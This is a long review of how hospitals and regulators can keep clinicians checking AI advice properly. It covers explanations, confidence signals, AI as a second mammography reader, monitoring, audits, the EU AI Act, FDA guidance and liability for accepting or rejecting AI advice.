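A good explanation helps a doctor learn more from checking the AI's advice, or check it with less effort. A coloured overlay on the lungs does little to help with either, because the doctor still has to interpret the X-ray. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom analyse each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. If so, a useless explanation can do harm by making doctors less likely to check the advice.

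An easy check also has to use the right source. In the warfarin example, a link from the drafted dose to the medicine list would only make the wrong dose look correct, while the clinician could spot the mistake by following a link to the warfarin clinic's latest note.

The wording and format of LLM advice matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, using a short description and at least one scan per case. Some worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

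| Format of GPT-4's advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but the last column gives little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often when it came with almost no explanation. The figures are hard to compare exactly because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format.

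Some of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when asked only for a diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared in an analysis limited to cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but it remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right.

A list of five diagnoses resembles the way doctors reason, but it may look complete and discourage them from considering a sixth.

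### Confidence signals

Software can show how likely each output is to be right instead of explaining it. Clinicians could then check doubtful outputs carefully and spend less time on the rest. This would reduce errors of commission and cause less under-reliance than making clinicians pause on every case.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the best test so far. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians in the treatment group saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation to warn them of possible errors. The rating and the colour of the light were based on an average across three LLMs from different families.

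The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points on average, so the signals may have prevented about half of the harm, though comparing separate trials is risky. If the whole 7.6-point difference came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. Because the two signals appeared together, nobody can tell which one helped.

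Jackson and colleagues found only two earlier studies of displays that showed the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when it showed high certainty. In Buçinca's experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone.

### When the signal is wrong

A traffic-light display can mislead clinicians in a new way, by showing a green light for a wrong recommendation. Other LLMs probably notice a planted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves. If all the models learned the same outdated advice, they may confidently agree on it.

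Suppose that physicians catch 30% of wrong recommendations when there is no light, 60% under a red light and 10% under a green one. The light then increases the number of errors caught only if

share of wrong recommendations marked red > (30% − 10%) ÷ (60% − 10%) = 40%

In an invented example, physicians catch 30 of every 100 wrong recommendations without the light. They would catch 50 if the light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations. If it turned red for only 20%, they would catch 20, and patients would be safer without it. A hospital could measure the real figures by testing physicians with and without the light on cases whose diagnosis is known.

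False red lights also matter, because clinicians who see mostly false warnings learn to ignore the warnings, as they did with sepsis alerts. If 10% of recommendations were wrong, and the light turned red for 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, 1,000 recommendations would produce 80 justified red lights and 90 false ones.

An early version of the traffic light appeared in mammography, where some computer-aided detection software drew a larger mark, or "prompt", when it calculated a higher probability of cancer. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight British readers examined each mammogram without the prompts, then viewed the prompts and decided whether to recall the woman.

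| Type of prompt | Recalled with a small prompt | Recalled with a large prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, woman with cancer | 71% | 94% |
| Mass, healthy woman | 5% | 10% |
| Calcium deposits, woman with cancer | 79% | 68% |
| Calcium deposits, healthy woman | 3% | 45% |

A large prompt on a healthy woman's mammogram wrongly signals high confidence, and readers recalled more of the healthy women who had one. The result for calcium deposits is based on only 11 women with large prompts. Among women with cancer, larger prompts were associated with more recalls for masses but not for calcium deposits.

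The study can't show that prompt size itself affected readers' decisions, because the software drew large prompts on the areas that looked most like cancer, which readers might have found suspicious anyway. Researchers would have to vary the size at random to separate the two explanations. Gilbert and colleagues cite an earlier, smaller study in which readers tended not to overrule prompts that the software had circled to show high confidence.

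### Software as a separate reader

Another remedy is to keep the AI's output off the clinician's screen. When software acts as a separate reader of mammograms, the first radiologist cannot anchor on its marks or search less carefully because of them. The difficulty then arises in arbitration, when people decide which reader was right.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second human reader with Google's software, using stored mammograms from 115,973 women screened in the UK. In the simulation, this cut ordinary readings by 46% and increased arbitration readings by 60%. If each arbitration reading takes as long as five ordinary ones, total reading time would fall by 32%. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together flagged about 18% more cancers than two human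 readers.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens next, using the same version of the software on mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases and could see the AI's marks and the earlier readers' decisions. The study followed the women for 39 months, so the sensitivities below include cancers found long after the screening that may not have been visible at the time.

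| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Cases needing arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage. The arbitrators rejected 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, 80 of which doctors had not found at the original screening. They also rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls, about 25 for every cancer they rejected. A programme that accepted all the AI's recalls would find more cancers but also call back thousands of healthy women.

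Some rejections were reasonable given the evidence the arbitrators had. Of the 84 rejected cancers whose position the researchers knew, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. In another 20 it had marked the cancer in at least one view but had also marked other areas, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the type of abnormality and a confidence score for each mark, reducing surplus marks, and using earlier mammograms in the AI's assessment. They did not test these changes.

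Arbitration rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, but by 22% at the centre that already reviewed every case either reader wanted to recall. A programme short of senior readers could therefore save ordinary reading time and still create a backlog in arbitration.

Some programmes can instead add AI after two people have read the images, which can catch cancers that both missed but adds to their work. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports that an additional AI reader led to 24 more cancers found and 70 more women recalled. Before routine use, the programme in the study raised the AI's threshold to suit its staffing, and the share of cases flagged for another look fell from about 11% to 7%.

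### Deferring uncertain cases to people

With deferral, software decides the cases in which it is confident and passes the others to a clinician. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an early Swedish simulation, published in 2020 by Dembrower and colleagues, with 547 women who had breast cancer and 6,817 who did not. No radiologist would read the examinations that the software scored lowest. Women with the highest scores would have further tests, such as MRI, even if two radiologists had found nothing. The researchers concluded that the scheme could halve radiologists' work and find some cancers earlier.

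Deferral depends on the same confidence signal as a traffic-light display, but a wrong signal has a worse effect under deferral. A radiologist who sees a misleading green light still has the mammogram on screen, whereas nobody looks at an examination that the software wrongly clears.

Clinicians also need to be better than the software at the cases it passes to them. They may not be, because an image that is hard for the software may also be hard for a radiologist. Everett and colleagues cite work by Wilder and colleagues on detecting the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes. Wilder's team modelled where pathologists tended to go wrong, and trained the software to be strongest there and to learn when to refer a case to a pathologist.

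A simpler rule could divide cases by type. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI recalled 7.1% of women at their first screening examination, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and flagged at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, it recalled more than the human readers did. One likely reason is that readers can compare a returning woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, while the AI can't. A programme could give the AI more responsibility for first examinations, though nobody has tested whether this would improve the final decisions.

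### Showing what the system covers and whether it is working

Reducing automation surprises requires a different display, one that shows what the software looks for, whether it has examined this patient, and whether the software itself has changed.

In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI could not be used for 8.7% of women, for example because they had breast implants or did not have exactly four images. Those women would still need two human readers. If the display showed a message such as "not read: implant", staff would know to arrange this.

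Changes in the threshold need to be visible too. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI on 9,266 new examinations at 12 London sites without letting the results affect care. The team had set the threshold using mammograms from 2016, and at first the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team reset the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If radiologists had been relying on the AI's marks, the reset would have changed what a mark meant. Showing the current threshold and the date it last changed would at least warn them.

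LLMs can omit part of their output. When the physician answered first, Everett's program left out the table comparing the physician's reasoning with the model's in 10% of cases. Ordinary software could detect a missing table and either request it again or alert the physician.

Accurate information about what the software can't do may give clinicians a reason to dismiss it when it is right. The arbitrators in Warren's study knew that the AI ignored earlier mammograms. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the cancers they wrongly rejected, compared with about half of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI group. Warren and colleagues suggest that this knowledge may have contributed to the rejections.

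Direct evidence for such displays is scarce. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends interfaces that help people keep track of what an AI agent is doing, but it is a position paper about software that carries out multi-step tasks, not a clinical trial. Jackson and colleagues found no study that gave clinicians feedback on how well they performed with AI. Readers in Warren's study wanted to learn which of the AI's marks had turned out to be cancer. That feedback could help them judge its marks better than a general statement of accuracy would.

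### Which remedy for which failure

The ratings below reflect only the evidence that a remedy reduces the failure in clinicians, so a large study of something else, such as workload, does not raise a remedy's rating.

| Remedy | Failure it targets | Strength of evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion before AI | Errors of commission through anchoring | Weak: the main trial planted no errors and favoured AI first for diagnosis and next steps | Extra time, and an LLM that echoes the physician |
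| Cognitive forcing | Errors of commission through quick acceptance | Weak: it worked in lay volunteers but did not improve overall accuracy | Under-reliance and delay |
| Explanations | Errors of commission when clinicians can't judge an output | Mixed: 13 studies disagree, and a biased model still misled clinicians | Wrong advice becomes more persuasive |
| Confidence signals | Errors of commission and under-reliance | Promising: one randomised trial with planted errors | Wrong advice under a green light |
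| AI as a separate reader | Anchoring and reduced search during the first reading | Moderate for similar accuracy with less reading, weak for preventing these failures | More arbitration, and rejection of correct recalls |
| Deferral of uncertain cases | Poor use of clinicians' attention | Weak: simulations on stored cases | Nobody reviews a case that the software wrongly clears |
| Display of scope and state | Automation surprise | Very weak: plausible, but almost untested | More to read, and a reason to dismiss correct outputs |

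## What hospitals and regulators can do

Clinicians can form an opinion before looking at the AI's, but they can't put some other safeguards in place themselves. Hospitals can count the AI's mistakes across thousands of patients and give clinicians more time to check its output, while legislatures, regulators and courts decide who pays when a patient is harmed. Most of the advice on these safeguards comes from professional bodies, insurers and lawyers, and researchers have tested very little of it in trials.

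### Silent running before launch

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends testing a tool's accuracy on the patients it will serve before introducing it. Those patients, and the local scanners and imaging protocols, may differ from the ones in the tool's training data. A hospital can test the tool in a silent run, in which the software analyses current patients but clinicians don't see the results. Staff later compare the results with the patients' diagnoses.

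During a silent run at London breast-screening sites, the team found that a threshold flagged too many women and corrected it before it could affect anyone's care. Hospitals might also have discovered the first Epic sepsis model's low sensitivity through a silent run before they relied on it.

The number of sick patients needed to estimate sensitivity is:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ m²

Here s is the expected sensitivity and m is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 138 patients with the condition. If 7% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital needs roughly 2,000 admissions. If 6 in 1,000 women have a visible breast cancer, a screening programme needs about 23,000 mammograms, so smaller programmes would have to pool their results or use stored mammograms. Using stored mammograms would not test whether the software works with the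 hospital's live data.

Clinicians never see the output during a silent run, so a hospital can't use one to predict how they will respond to it. The hospital has to study their responses after launch, preferably in one department first.

### Monitoring for drift

The share of patients the software flags is the quickest thing to monitor because it doesn't depend on a later diagnosis. Suppose a tool normally flags 10% of 500 examinations a week. Chance alone would rarely take the weekly count outside 30 to 70 (three standard deviations either side of 50). If a fault doubled the rate, staff would probably know within a week. The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020 would have crossed such a limit, and a regular count of each alert could have revealed that the thyroid-test reminder had stopped appearing, a fault that lasted for years.

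The flag rate can stay the same while accuracy falls if the software misses more sick patients and flags more healthy ones. Detecting this requires confirmed outcomes from many clinicians' patients, as the earlier sample-size calculation showed. Treatment also complicates the comparison, because a patient who gets antibiotics soon after a sepsis alert may never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The hospital would then count a useful alert as false.

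Someone also has to act on the monitoring results. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises hospitals in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* to record their monitoring thresholds, who may change them, how staff should report problems, and which version of each tool was in use at any time.

### Audits and practice without AI

Sánchez concludes that both assisted and unassisted performance need to be measured directly. A hospital could do this by switching the software off for randomly chosen sessions. Random choice matters because, in the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors may have reserved the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have polyps.

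If an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28% of 200 unassisted examinations, the margin of error on that rate is about six percentage points, as large as the fall reported in Poland. If 20 endoscopists each did 100 such examinations, the margin for the department's rate would be about two points. An audit can therefore show that a department's performance has slipped before it can show which doctors are responsible.

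Switching the software off can also harm patients. If AI raises detection by 4.9 percentage points, as it did at the American veterans' facilities, then for every 200 examinations done without it, about 10 patients would leave with an adenoma that the doctor could have found with AI. Testing doctors on stored images or video avoids this harm. But doctors who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, so these tests are better at detecting lost skill than reduced effort.

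Aviation has a precedent for scheduled practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems does not reinforce manual flying skills. It encouraged but did not require them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions and workload allowed.

Pilots can practice flying manually during a quiet stretch of flight, with a colleague watching, and can rehearse emergencies in a simulator. Hospitals can have clinicians practice on stored cases, but switching off the AI for real patients may deprive those patients of a benefit. Using the AI as a second reader avoids that problem, because the radiologist reads every scan unaided before the AI's findings are shown.

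No trial has shown that scheduled practice preserves clinicians' skills, and the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies point in different directions.

The argument for unaided practice is stronger for trainees. Natali (2025) warns that they may miss chances to develop independent judgement if AI keeps supplying the answers. A hospital could have trainees read some cases alone, then review their answers and the AI's with a supervisor.

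### Test cases planted in the workload

Airport screening systems insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. When a screener reports or misses one, the system reveals that the weapon was artificial and records the result. This gives screeners regular feedback on a task in which real weapons are extremely rare. In laboratory experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching for common targets with feedback.

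A breast-screening programme could plant old mammograms with confirmed cancers that its AI had failed to mark among the mammograms its readers check. A reader might otherwise see only about three such cancers a year. Adding 20 a year would take each reader about 12 minutes, at 36 seconds per mammogram.

Even 20 planted cancers could reveal a large decline in a reader's performance. In Taib's experiment, readers found 71% of such cancers without AI and 39% with it. If a programme investigated every reader who found 10 or fewer of the 20, it would pick out 89% of readers performing at the lower rate and wrongly pick out about 4% of those performing at the higher rate. It would be much worse at detecting a small decline.

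When hospitals plant test cases in the normal workload, staff must remove each fictional patient before anyone sends an appointment letter. Readers may recognise a planted case if it has no earlier images. A wrong dose planted in an AI-drafted message would be dangerous unless the system blocked the message from reaching the patient. NHS breast-screening readers already take regular tests on known cases through the PERFORMS scheme, but those tests are separate from their normal work. The evidence for mixing test cases into the workload comes mainly from baggage screening and laboratories, not from clinics that use AI.

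### Why an override rate can't be read alone

Most hospitals already have an indicator that takes less work to collect, the override rate, but it doesn't show on its own whether clinicians are reading the system's outputs. Clinicians who reject almost nothing may be checking an excellent system and finding few mistakes, or they may be accepting its outputs unread. A very high rate may mean that most alerts are useless, or that clinicians have stopped reading them and are dismissing the important ones too.

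As the medication alert example showed, careful and careless prescribers can have the same high override rate. Careful and careless users can also have the same low override rate, as in these invented figures for a diagnostic tool that gives 20 wrong outputs in 1,000.

| What the clinician does | Override rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the outputs, rejecting 16 wrong and 4 right | 2% | Catches 16 of 20 errors |
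| Rejects 20 outputs at random | 2% | Catches no errors or one, on average |

To tell these clinicians apart, a hospital must find out which outputs were right. It could ask a second clinician to review a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs without knowing what the first clinician decided. Experts in the Kenyan trial of an LLM in primary care did something similar for the LLM's red warnings. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, because it may be the first sign that an update has changed the software.

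### Time to check

A hospital can estimate how much time its staff will need for checking AI output. If a doctor receives 40 AI-drafted replies a day and needs 90 seconds to check each one against the record, the checks take an hour a day. A hospital that sets aside no time for them should expect doctors to stay late, see fewer patients or skim the drafts. Duke set aside nurses' time for reviewing sepsis scores, but none of the studies covered here randomly assigned clinicians more or less time for checking.

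### Incident reports and the AI's silence

A hospital can also learn from individual mistakes, but staff may not realise that AI contributed to one. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, consider a chest X-ray program that detects 95% of lung nodules. When the program and the radiologist both miss one, the incident record shows only the radiologist's mistake. They call the underlying habit of treating a missing alert as reassurance "AI Omission Trust" and suggest that incident reports will seldom reveal it.

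They also argue that asking for an opinion before showing the AI's output can't help when the AI flags nothing, because no recommendation triggers the request. That is true only if the hospital asks for opinions just on flagged cases, which would reveal the flag. Radiologists who record an opinion on every X-ray before seeing the AI's result are protected whether or not the AI finds anything, but this takes more work.

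Hospitals can close the gap in the incident record more easily by storing what the software showed for every patient, including "no findings". Investigators could then look it up whenever a missed diagnosis comes to light. They would also need to check a sample of correct diagnoses to learn how often clinicians found the disease when the software did not flag it.

### What health systems report about skill loss

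Several American health systems raised the problem publicly in 2026. Banner Health's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills, and the system applies a scrutiny framework to every AI tool before trainees can use it (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). This screening limits trainees' exposure to unsuitable tools, but a hospital still has to test the trainees to know whether they are learning.

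Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked which skills clinicians need to retain and said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, also reports a more optimistic view from surgeon Nabil Chehade of MetroHealth in Ohio. Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, he said, the technology improved until they could handle many complications without opening it.

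That history is encouraging for AI only if the software can eventually deal with its own failures. A surgeon can see bleeding and respond with better instruments, but a doctor who can no longer recognise a polyp may never know that the software missed one.

Marc Benoy, chief nursing informatics officer at Summa Health in Ohio, emphasized education in *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care* (Becker's Hospital Review). He warned that nurses can come to trust a system too much if they don't understand how it reaches its conclusions. Training may help, but physicians in Qazi's trial still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The statements from Banner, Duke, MetroHealth and Summa describe concerns and policies but give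 no evidence that any policy has preserved a skill.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include most clinical AI tools. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain how the law divides responsibilities between the companies that supply these systems and the hospitals that use them.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

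This last duty covers only awareness of automation bias. Nobody has to measure the bias or show that it has fallen, so a supplier might try to comply with just a warning and a training module.

Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. They must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The requirement for authority is important because some of the American nurses surveyed by their union could not change a score they disagreed with. A hospital could reasonably count time for checking as part of that support, but the article does not specify how much.

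Hospitals must keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short in breast screening, where a missed cancer may be discovered two years later.

Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a European study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act. The deadline they give, August 2026, was the general date for high-risk systems. The original deadline for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, was August 2027, and a 2026 amendment moved it to August 2028 for most AI medical devices. European medical device law continues to apply in the meantime, but it will be longer before hospitals have an enforceable duty to provide competent oversight.

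### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, the FDA's authority over decision support software depends partly on whether clinicians can check the software. Under a law passed in 2016, some decision support is not a medical device, so companies can sell it without the agency's review. The FDA explains how it applies the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026.

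Software qualifies for the exemption only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

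To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that companies explain the software's purpose, the data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The professional should also be able to see whether patient information is missing. A warning that names two interacting drugs and links to the evidence could meet the condition. A risk score from a complicated model is harder to review. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to meet the condition because the clinician may not have time to review its recommendations.

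The FDA's test requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but not that they actually do so. Even among students who opened the correct reference entry in Lyell's prescribing experiment, nearly half still followed a false warning. The FDA does not assess software that passes the test, so the clinician's own review may be the main remaining safeguard.

The 2026 revision also relaxed the agency's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Earlier guidance had favoured a list of options, but the experiment with radiologists and GPT-4 suggests that a list is not necessarily safer.

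### Liability for accepting or rejecting advice

A clinician can face a negligence claim after agreeing with AI or disagreeing with it.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician accepts** | Little reason for a claim | The patient may argue that the clinician failed to use independent judgement |
| **Clinician rejects** | The patient may argue that the clinician ignored a warning | Little reason for a claim |

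Researchers used mock juries to test the legal risk of rejecting correct AI advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two simulated lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had not, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had also missed the problem.

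Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. The error rate is relevant because a radiologist who rejects a flag may have correctly rejected many false ones before. The patients in those cases have no reason to sue, so a jury sees only the rejection that turned out badly.

Michael Bernstein, who led the research, fears that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. In the London arbitration study, accepting every recall the AI suggested would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each additional cancer found, which gives an idea of the possible scale. Bernstein's team found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, but doctors need time to do this.

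Clinicians also take a legal risk when they accept wrong advice. The Medical Protection Society (MPS), which defends doctors against claims, gave the example of an AI that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin and causes severe bleeding. It warned that clinicians could be "held wholly liable" under current British product law, according to a Guardian story quoted by Patient Safety Learning. The MPS objects to doctors automatically absorbing liability for tools that others developed or supplied, but it does not oppose AI in the NHS, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

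NHS staff don't usually pay negligence claims personally, even when they are legally responsible. NHS Resolution's schemes cover these claims when staff use AI to care for NHS patients as part of their job, even if the hospital has not approved the tool. The schemes don't cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence. A claim can still damage a clinician's reputation or lead to an investigation.

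Reports of the first NHS claims involving AI appeared in 2026, but English courts have not yet clarified what standard of care applies. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects courts to keep using the existing test, under which a clinician is generally not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would support the decision and their reasoning withstands logical analysis. A radiologist could be negligent for using AI without proper oversight, or for refusing without good reason to use an effective tool. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) call the second issue "professional exigibility", the point at which a validated tool becomes established and accessible enough for patients to expect its use.

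The hospital has its own duty to the patient and probably can't avoid it by blaming defective software. It may recover money from the developer, particularly if the contract provides for this. But a patient could struggle to get compensation if the clinician acted reasonably and the software was wrong. Clyde & Co notes that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may cover radiology equipment with built-in AI but not a standalone chatbot. The Law Commission plans to review the definition of a product.

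Clyde & Co and NHS Resolution advise clinicians to record why they followed or rejected AI advice. The record could help in court and make clinicians think, but a stock phrase such as "AI result reviewed" would do little for the patient.

### Does required oversight protect patients?

Supporters of human oversight argue that an accurate diagnosis is only part of a medical decision. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an article by Parsons and Rodman, who say that a clinician must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) also insists that doctors remain central to care. The AMA represents doctors and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but patients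 do benefit from some human checks, such as the arbitration in London that prevented thousands of unnecessary recalls.

Critics respond that the law can make clinicians responsible for mistakes they have little chance of catching. Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted by Bettelheim, argue that responsibility "unduly shifts" to the human because people believe the human controls the technology. They found that people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Elish, the anthropologist who studied Duke's sepsis system, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely control.

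Critics of mandatory human review can also point to evidence on performance. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians reviewed an LLM's answers, and the final results were less accurate than the LLM's own. Requiring a person to approve every output would not have protected those hypothetical patients on average, although it would have meant that someone could be named in a lawsuit.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as oversight. Tambone and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires the competence and independence to question the system, not just a person's formal presence. A nurse with no access to the underlying data, or a doctor with ten seconds per case, would not meet that standard even if their hospital had assigned them to oversee the system.

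In November 2026, the AMA called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Moving some liability to developers would give them a stronger reason to fix their software. A complete shield could give clinicians less reason to check the software's output, so a law might protect only those who used the tool as intended and reviewed its output with reasonable care.

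British rules are still changing. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating healthcare AI, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Regulators in any country could make an oversight requirement easier to test by asking hospitals what share of planted errors their staff catch under normal working conditions. Neither the EU AI Act nor the FDA's decision support guidance requires hospitals to measure this.
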